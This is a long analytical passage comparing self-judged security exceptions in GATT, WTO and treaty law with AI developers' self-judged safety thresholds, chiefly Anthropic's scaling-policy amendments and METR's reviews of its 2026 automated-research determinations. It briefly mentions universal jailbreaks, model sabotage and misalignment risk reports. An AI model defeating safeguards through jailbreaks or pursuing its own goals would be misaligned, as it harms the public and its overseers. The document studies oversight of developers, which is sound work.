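The second concerned American limits on dairy imports. Congress had borrowed the exception's language in the law that imposed them, calling them necessary for "essential security interests" in "the existing emergency in international relations". Denmark's delegate agreed with a Canadian colleague that national security had little to do with cheese. The American government could have cited this wording, but it admitted that the restrictions broke the GATT. A senior agriculture official had warned senators that if the United States used the exception to protect a few products, other countries would have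 "a good excuse" to use it against American farm exports. The GATT's members responded by allowing the Netherlands to limit its imports of American flour, and renewed that permission every year until 1959.

The official's warning is direct evidence of restraint motivated by self-interest, but it less clearly shows respect for the rule. The restraint did not extend to removing the restrictions, which Congress had softened but not repealed by 1952.

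The other reading is that governments stretched the exception and their partners let them. Several lesser-known disputes offer some support for this, although not all of them involve doubtful claims.

| Measure | Security reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian limits on imports of penicillin, discussed from 1970 | A local supply in an emergency | A GATT group noted in 1971 that other countries managed without such limits; Austria kept them until 1990 |
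| American quota on oil imports, discussed in 1970 | Distance from some major suppliers | The European Communities said that the quota benefited American oil companies; the working group never met again |
| European withdrawal of trade concessions from Yugoslavia, 1991 | Risk of instability from the fighting there | GATT members agreed to a panel, but Yugoslavia broke up |
| Nicaraguan tax on goods from Honduras and Colombia, 1999 | Military tension over a sea boundary | The WTO agreed to a panel, but it never got any members |
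| Brazilian import licences for nitrocellulose, disputed from 2013 | Its use as an explosive | The European Union said that the industrial kind went into ink and nail varnish; talks were still going on in 2018 |

Sweden's footwear quotas are the best test of the two readings, because Sweden was at peace and gave its reasons in writing. Much of its explanation was about the industry. Sweden wanted time to remedy "serious difficulties" that had begun in the 1960s, which it blamed on high production costs and its own liberal trade policy. It applied the quotas to all suppliers and set no date for ending them. A government trying to protect its shoemakers from cheaper imports would have done much the same.

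Sweden, though, was a neutral country that could not count on allies for supplies, including boots, in a war. Keeping some domestic production could plausibly have helped, so the quotas might have passed the plausibility test that WTO panels now use. But Sweden would probably have failed before a panel reached that test, since a declining industry is not an emergency in international relations. The officials may have been sincere about a measure that the exception did not cover. Alford's claim about good faith could then be true of Sweden, and the critics would still be right that an invalid claim had gone unchallenged.

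Timing could help to decide between the readings. A real security measure should begin and end with the danger, whereas a disguised trade measure should depend on how an industry is doing. Sweden's quotas look more like a trade measure, and the Falklands sanctions more like a security measure. Internal records would also help, because officials are often franker with colleagues or legislators than with foreign governments, as the agriculture official was in 1951.

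It is unclear why other governments kept quiet. They may have found a claim convincing, thought a complaint pointless, or wanted to keep the exception available for themselves. One hint of the last motive is that the European Communities opposed any further interpretation of Article XXI in 1986, four years after using it against Argentina, and called it an "essential safety valve". The panel in Russia's transit case surveyed practice up to 2017 and sensibly gave no weight to silence. But the WTO survey also left out notifications that caused no debate, so it cannot show how many unchallenged claims were weak. The disputed claims can't be used to estimate this either, because they were presumably among the most doubtful.

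The record therefore supports Alford's claim about restraint better than the claim about good faith. *Separating the Political from the Economic* quotes that panel, which also found that members had "generally exercised restraint". Governments used the exception sparingly, but how honestly they used it is mostly unknown. The same caution applies to AI developers, because outsiders seldom have the evidence to challenge a threshold determination.

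### Appeals that nobody can hear

This restraint weakened in the late 2010s. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) describes the security exceptions as "practically in hibernation" until recently. Then Ukraine brought a complaint against Russia, Qatar brought complaints against its neighbours, and the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, says that after more than seven decades of self-restraint, trade restrictions spread in the name of security.

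Panels now issued the rulings the GATT had never produced, but most had no legal effect because the losing government appealed to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and until they adopt it, the loser has no duty to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, a month after the panel ruled against it over the pirate broadcaster beoutQ. The appeal could not settle the dispute, which Qatar and Saudi Arabia formally ended in 2022 after restoring relations in January 2021.

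In December 2022, WTO panels recommended that the United States bring its steel and aluminium tariffs into line with its obligations, as Third World Network reported. The American government immediately rejected the reports and said it would not remove the tariffs because of them. It maintained that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's decisions about its own security. In January 2023, it appealed these reports and the one on origin marking for Hong Kong. By June 2025, it had raised the tariffs on both metals to 50 per cent for most countries.

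As a result, the only WTO report on the security exception that members have adopted is the one on Russia's transit restrictions, where the state invoking the exception won. The unadopted reports still give reasons that other governments can use and later panels can follow. But a government whose win is in an unadopted report can only negotiate or retaliate without permission, and retaliation may itself break the rules. China won its case against the steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, then lost another in 2023 over the duties it had imposed in response, and appealed the 2023 report.

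Some WTO members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them.

A working Appellate Body would not guarantee compliance either. In 1983, two years before the embargo, the United States cut Nicaragua's share of its sugar import quota. It did not invoke the security exception and told the panel it was not trying to defend the cut "in GATT terms". The panel ruled against it, and in March 1984 the GATT's members adopted the report without American opposition. The United States then refused to restore the quota until the two countries had resolved their wider dispute. In 1990, when it lifted the embargo, it announced that it would restore the quota.

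### The April 2025 tariffs

In April 2025, President Trump declared large and persistent American trade deficits a national emergency. He imposed a 10 per cent tariff on imports from almost every country and announced higher rates for dozens of them. When China challenged this at the WTO, the United States answered that the tariffs concerned national security and that WTO dispute settlement could not review such matters.

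This was a much broader claim than most of the earlier ones. Sweden had named one industry and explained what it would need from it in a war. A trade deficit is an ordinary economic condition, and the United States had run one every year since the 1970s. A panel that followed the 2022 steel and aluminium reports, which found no emergency, would very probably have rejected this claim too, but the United States could have appealed.

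American courts did stop the tariffs. Several small importers sued, arguing that the law the president had used, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, did not allow any tariffs. They won in the Court of International Trade in May 2025 and in a federal appeals court that August. In February 2026, the Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three. It based its decision on the meaning of the statute and did not rule on whether trade deficits were an emergency or whether the tariffs complied with WTO rules.

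The judges decided what kind of action the law permitted but did not review the president's assessment of the danger. WTO panels treat the objective elements in Article XXI in a similar way. The importers' victory had practical effect because the government accepts that the Supreme Court's judgments bind it, but does not accept that WTO panel rulings on security matters do.

The Supreme Court struck down only the tariffs for which the president had misread his powers under American law, and he replaced them almost at once with a general tariff under the Trade Act of 1974. That act limits such tariffs to 15 per cent and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days. The steel and aluminium tariffs, which WTO panels had found unlawful, survived because they rest on a different law that does authorise the president to restrict imports for national security.

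### The reform talks in late 2026

WTO members promised in 2022 to have a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024 but missed that deadline. Ministers spent a day discussing reform in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without a meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a chronology of the talks. *TIMELINE* found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. Members had moved closer only on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and they still disagreed on the details.

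Accounts of the autumn meetings differ in tone. The WTO (2026) reported that members at a session on 23 October welcomed progress and saw a clear shift towards substance. Four days later, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged that the talks had produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. Even progress in these talks would not necessarily revive appeals, because members are discussing dispute settlement separately. The talks cover decision-making, development, fair competition and what the WTO calls "foundational issues".

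## How states and developers rewrite their commitments when review tightens

A government that loses before a tribunal can word its next treaty to prevent a similar ruling. After the ICJ held in 1986 that a security exception without the words "it considers" was not self-judging, the United States made such wording standard in its investment treaties. Canada, Japan and Turkey also adopted it, and the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on trade and investment in energy, includes it too. Courts and tribunals then began to accept that they could review even these explicit clauses for good faith, and some states turned to reinforced clauses, which bar that review.

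### "Shall find that the exception applies"

The trade agreement that the United States and Peru signed in April 2006 lets each side apply measures "that it considers necessary" for its essential security. A footnote adds that if a party invokes this exception in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". If Peru cancelled an American company's mining concession and cited national security, the company could still take its claim to arbitration, but once Peru invoked the exception, the arbitrators would have to accept that it applied. They could not ask whether the cancellation had any plausible connection with security, which is the test Saudi Arabia failed at the WTO. The exception also doesn't list circumstances such as war or traffic in arms, so it lacks the kind of objective condition on which the United States lost its steel case.

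The United States agreed to similar footnotes with Panama, Colombia and South Korea in 2006 and 2007. South Korea included one in its 2014 trade agreement with Australia.

India pursues the same aim with annexes and exchanges of letters. The annex to its 2018 investment treaty with Belarus makes a state's decision on security grounds "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may review it. The same applies to the state's decision to invoke the exception, even after arbitration has begun. India has included this annex in every investment treaty it has concluded since 2018. It has also tried to extend the idea to older treaties, such as its 2009 treaty with Bangladesh, where a joint note issued by the two states in 2017 gave the exception the same meaning.

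The earliest reinforced clauses came too soon to be a reaction to good-faith review. India's first dates from 2005. The Peru agreement came six months before the *LG&E* tribunal remarked that it would review even a self-judging clause for good faith, and two years before the ICJ first carried out such a review. But American drafters had seen the *CMS* tribunal refuse in 2005 to let Argentina judge its own emergency, and they may have expected tribunals to go further. India's later annexes are more plausibly a reaction to good-faith review.

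Lauterpacht's objection applies almost fully to the Peru footnote, because a party that can defeat any claim by invoking the exception has promised very little that a tribunal could enforce. But Peru saw the footnote before it signed, and it gained the same right to invoke the exception.

Some states have instead supported review. Several recent investment treaties keep the words "it considers" but forbid states to use the exception arbitrarily, which writes something like good-faith review into the treaty. Most of the governments that gave their views in Russia's transit case also supported the panel's power to review the use of the exception. After winning, Russia praised the panel's report as a "historic contribution", while the United States called it "seriously flawed".

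### Correcting a rule, clarifying it or escaping it

The United States needed Peru's consent to the footnote, and India needed Bangladesh's consent to the joint note. A developer can change its framework without anyone else's consent, so outsiders have more reason to ask why it did. The developer may be correcting a rule that failed to serve its purpose, clarifying an ambiguous one, or getting out of one that works as intended but has become too burdensome.

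In April 1984, the United States tried to escape a lawsuit by Nicaragua at the ICJ. Three days before Nicaragua filed, it announced that its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. The United States had promised in its 1946 declaration to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. The court held it to the promise and heard the case. The American motive was easy to see from the timing, the lack of notice and the change's potential to end the case.

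The same signs help in judging a developer's amendment. The most informative is whether the change affects a pending decision, which an outsider can test by applying the old and new wording to the same model. If the result is the same, the developer gained little from the change. Timing is easier to observe but is weaker evidence, because people often discover a rule's flaws only when they first apply it. Notice is the weakest evidence of motive, since a company can openly announce a change meant to evade a commitment. But if it publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reasons in advance, others can object before the change takes effect.

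A developer making an honest correction can also avoid suspicion by applying the old wording to the model it is about to release and the new wording to later ones.

### Anthropic's amendments of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own breaches of its scaling policy and rewrote several of the rules concerned. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the short interval had led to rushed testing. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, and it removed that ambiguity. The longer interval looks like a correction, because excusing a three-day delay would not have required three more months. Still, Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and if a company relaxes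 each rule it breaks, its policy will eventually place few limits on it.

The amendment of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic groups its safeguards into levels, and the third, ASL-3, includes a standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The amendment extended the exception to all insiders under a state's control and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

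Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The main danger that called for ASL-3 was that many people might get help with biological or chemical weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft of the model's weights by one of the few employees capable of it. This comparison of likelihoods is sensible, but a single theft could also give many people an unguarded model, because the thief could copy the weights and pass them on.

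The timing suggests that Anthropic amended the standard to escape it, but the test of a pending decision is inconclusive because Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether it could already have met the older standard. If it could have, the amendment made no difference to the release; otherwise, the amendment allowed Anthropic to say that it had complied.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment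 in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

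By that account, no pending decision changed. But the rule was getting closer to having an effect. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the earlier rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down while competitors kept building, which would have been commercially devastating. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave a more directly competitive reason,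 telling *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky was defending the change, so he had a reason to stress the old rule's drawbacks. But few companies would volunteer such an admission, and it describes a general problem with self-judged commitments: the more serious the consequences of a positive finding, the more the party making it wants a negative one. An outside judge would relieve that pressure without weakening the rule. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of a positive finding, which may make its determinations more honest but also makes them matter less.

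Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and on models it calls "highly capable", meaning those past its threshold for automated research:

- It has, or will imminently have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
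- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If even one serious competitor is careless, neither duty applies. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation. Uncertainty therefore favours continuing, whereas a developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability treats uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards.

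Whether version 3.0 corrected the policy or escaped it depends on what the pause was for. If it was meant to keep the whole world's risk low, one company's pause might well have failed, and the rule was flawed. If it was meant to stop Anthropic from creating unacceptable risks itself, the rule would have worked, and Anthropic gave it up because of the burden. Anthropic had described the policy in the second way for more than two years, so "escape" seems the more accurate word. But it made the change openly and published its reasons, which was better than leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep.

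Anthropic replaced binding requirements for future safeguards with a roadmap of public goals, and it judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of completed or substantially modified goals, so readers can compare them with the results. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic recorded this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

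Anthropic has also paused without being required to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive lists such steps as voluntary actions. Because these steps are voluntary, Anthropic can also end them when it chooses.

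### Rewording the thresholds

Anthropic has twice reworded its threshold for automated research since version 3.0 of its policy. The original wording referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance.

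The two readings set very different bars. In Anthropic's example, a year at double the usual rate brings an 81-fold gain. If computing power improves only by its normal factor of three, algorithms, which also normally improve threefold, must supply the rest:

- 81 ÷ 3 = 27
- 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of progress in algorithms

Researchers would therefore have to improve algorithms three times as fast. That takes much more than three times the labour, because they also need computing power to run experiments. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If computing power is fixed, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would at first need roughly four to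 nine times the labour, far more than doubled productivity would provide, and more still once the easier discoveries are gone.

Version 3.1 still looks like a clarification, even though it triggers Anthropic's duties later. The older wording was about progress, so the reading Anthropic chose is the more natural one.

On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic addressed another uncertain case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace might just continue.

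The reason fits the stated purpose, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic fixed the set of models for its August risk report one week later, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. To test whether the rewording was an escape, an outsider would have to apply the old and new wordings to those models, using internal evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic gave good notice of the change, explaining it in its changelog and including a section on rule changes in the August report. A 10 November filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), is also some evidence against an escape, because in it Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold after all.

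Anthropic gave much less explanation for revising its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May. It said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic has in mind weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19, and gives the example of a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's thresholds have moved from simple to more detailed statements. Detail gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also narrow a threshold. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing which words changed, but its one-line explanation is not enough to show why.

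Some amendments tightened outside scrutiny. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose redactions from its public risk reports, but it also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

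When OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks and added the exception that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. Two months earlier, in the second version of its own framework, Google DeepMind had described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 was therefore not new.

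In September 2025, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its commitments, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. An industry-wide drift towards weaker rules would not explain that addition.

OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it would "evolve" its framework deserves closer attention because it came in the same month as the company's finding on Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI had no detailed standard for a critical model, so it had to write one while a decision under that standard was pending. Filling such a gap may be unavoidable, but the developer then writes the standard knowing which model will have to meet it.

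### A second document for the law

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its scaling policy. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies, calls the framework significantly thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. SB 53 made this vague text enforceable, but not the detailed commitments in the scaling policy. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

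Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Dario Amodei's public reply, which defended both this framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also says that it wants to keep its scaling policy focused on the most serious risks and that the law defines "catastrophic risk" differently. These are good reasons for having two documents, but they do not explain why the legal one commits Anthropic to less, since a text that covers additional legal duties would normally be longer and more demanding.

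The law is a more likely explanation. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so every specific promise adds legal risk. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less, as the United States reduced its risk of losing an arbitration by adding a footnote.

In its legal text, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation, which it had removed from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and counts much smaller disasters as severe. But it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, without specifying which ones each tier of risk requires, and says it "may" consult outside experts. The law seems to have led OpenAI to address a wider range of dangers without making much firmer promises about them.

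Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to give outsiders time to object to an amendment. Anthropic must publish any new version of its scaling policy on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of an update, so it could release a model under new wording before the public had seen it. By contrast, when North Korea gave three months' notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other governments had time to persuade it to stay.

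## Anthropic's 2026 decisions on its AI research threshold

In 2026, Anthropic decided three times whether AI was automating or dramatically speeding up its own research. It decided in February and August that it had not reached the threshold, and in November that it had. Outsiders can usually judge such decisions only by what a developer publishes, but METR also saw private evidence behind these decisions and published its opinion of that evidence.

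The questions that courts and panels ask about self-judged security decisions can also be usefully asked about a developer's decisions. A reviewer would decide objective matters for itself, such as dates, arithmetic and how many people gave a particular answer. It would ask what reasons Anthropic gave, and whether an honest company could plausibly have reached the same decision from the same evidence. If it had access to private documents, it could also compare them with the public ones to see how candid Anthropic had been.

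### A survey of sixteen employees

In early February, Anthropic's policy still contained an older threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to describe the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold.

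Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people initially chose an answer higher than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

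METR found several faults in this method. Respondents who put the chance at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as those who put it near zero, so the survey could not show that the chance was low. The framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

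METR worried that employees might feel pressure to give a less alarming answer in the follow-up conversations, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even without pressure, the procedure could correct only overestimates of the model. If several of the five had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven probably had too, and Anthropic had no comparable check on whether they had underestimated the model.

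One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below half, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and prepared an updated review without the objection.

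METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic's decision would pass good-faith review. The miscount is an objective error, but correcting one answer would not have changed the outcome. Anthropic explained its reasons in enough detail for METR to find faults in them, and it had disclosed the five higher answers when it released the model. It also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk because it did not want to rely entirely on a subjective assessment. Finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have called for the same kind of report, so Anthropic would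 have had little reason to publish one if it had only wanted to escape the threshold.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument rather than to the survey. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before it could do that. Research could go much faster if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction, even if AI could not replace any senior researcher. Anthropic would meet its threshold in this way in November.

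### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had replaced the old threshold with the current one. The company meets the current threshold if its models could replace all its researchers, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automation.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The report also covered a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. Mowshowitz notes that this model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how far models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August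 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, describes the company as noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Anthropic's best tests on set tasks were no longer informative.

The decision therefore depended on the pace of research. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

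METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Those figures are not public, so nobody else can repeat the calculation, but it is easy to work out how close 1.97 is to the threshold:

- At twice the normal pace, two years of progress take one year. At 1.97 times, they take one year and about six days.
- In Anthropic's own example, a year at twice the normal pace brings an 81-fold gain. A year at 1.97 times the pace brings about a 76-fold gain.

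Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for a six-day difference to matter. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which seems right. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the public wording, "less than two", could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because its public and private statements do not contradict each other. A company can believe that it has probably not doubled its pace and still think it plausible that it has. Anthropic also showed METR the private version and allowed it to describe the difference, which it is unlikely to have done if it meant to deceive. Still, Anthropic gave the public its best guess without disclosing how uncertain it was.

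In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

The policy's wording supports Anthropic on this point. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, but the policy requires only that automation be "plausible" as a substantial cause. Since "plausible" applies only to the cause, a plausible doubling is not enough. But the threshold's purpose supports the opposite reading. METR calls it an early warning threshold, and it would give rather little warning if it were met only once the danger was more likely than not.

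The "not yet" in August describes the pace at the time, but the policy uses the word "expect", so the threshold also depends on what Anthropic expected. If its July forecasts already showed future models arriving at twice the old pace, Anthropic had met the threshold under the reading it adopted in November, whatever the pace was at the time. A reviewer would want those forecasts more than any other document. METR saw forecasts for future models as part of its wider investigation, but Anthropic did not let it publish them.

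Based on the public information, a good-faith reviewer would uphold the August decision. Anthropic gave a number, explained which indicators it came from, and reached a conclusion that most of the experts who saw the private evidence thought more likely than not. The reviewer would fault the public wording, though, much as the ICJ upheld France's refusal to send the Borrel file but found that France had not properly explained it.

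A reviewer needs little access to find a fault of this kind. The WTO panel in the Saudi case compared the government's actions with its stated policy, and here a reviewer only has to compare two versions of a document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the internal report for METR, was based on that report alone. The same access would have been enough to notice the sentence about plausibly exceeding two, but not to find out how fast Anthropic's research was going.

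### METR's own estimate

METR tried to answer that larger question in a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and examine internal data, including training records, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

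METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

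Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The data on unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. Someone who plotted only the released models could still argue this. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose to about 1.9 with the latest of the unreleased models included, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model. Even an outsider who knew everything about the models Anthropic sold would therefore have lacked some of the most useful data.

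The public also cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same, which is the danger the threshold is meant to address. The reason is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of information are missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot check, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

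METR, which had access to the redacted material, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. This weakens the idea that outsiders disagree with developers only because they have seen less of the evidence.

Cotra concluded from the published assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. She noted that Anthropic staff informally put the boost from their internal models at about twelve times, close to the tenfold increase in research labour that she roughly estimated a doubling would now require. METR's objections to the February survey also apply to the staff figure, since employees may not be good at estimating how much AI helps them.

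There are also two gaps between what METR measured and what the policy describes:

- METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, such as those in benchmarks. The policy concerns "aggregate capabilities", which presumably include messier work that may be improving more slowly.
- METR compared the recent pace with the pace over a fixed earlier period. Anthropic must also compare it with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. If part of that earlier period was unusually fast, doubling it is a higher bar.

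The second gap could matter a good deal. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident its speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, and a fast year without AI's help would raise the baseline. But Anthropic also believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. A reviewer could largely settle from the company's records whether 2025 counts as a fast year without AI or as the start of the acceleration, which is true of few other parts of this dispute.

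Both gaps make it less certain that Anthropic had observed the required doubling. They matter less to whether Anthropic expected one, so Cotra's conclusion about that part of the threshold is stronger.

### Where a stricter standard would disagree

Good-faith review would pass both of Anthropic's negative decisions. A reviewer could apply several stricter standards, and these give different answers.

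| Standard | February: Opus 4.6 had not crossed | August: the July models had not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Passes | Passes, with a fault in the public wording |
| The reasons given must support the decision | Fails, because the survey was too weak | The private report probably passes; the public one gave too little of the uncertainty |
| The reviewer decides afresh | Passes, since METR agreed about the model | Close, but most researchers leaned Anthropic's way |
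| The developer must rule a crossing out | Fails on the survey | Fails on Anthropic's own private statement |

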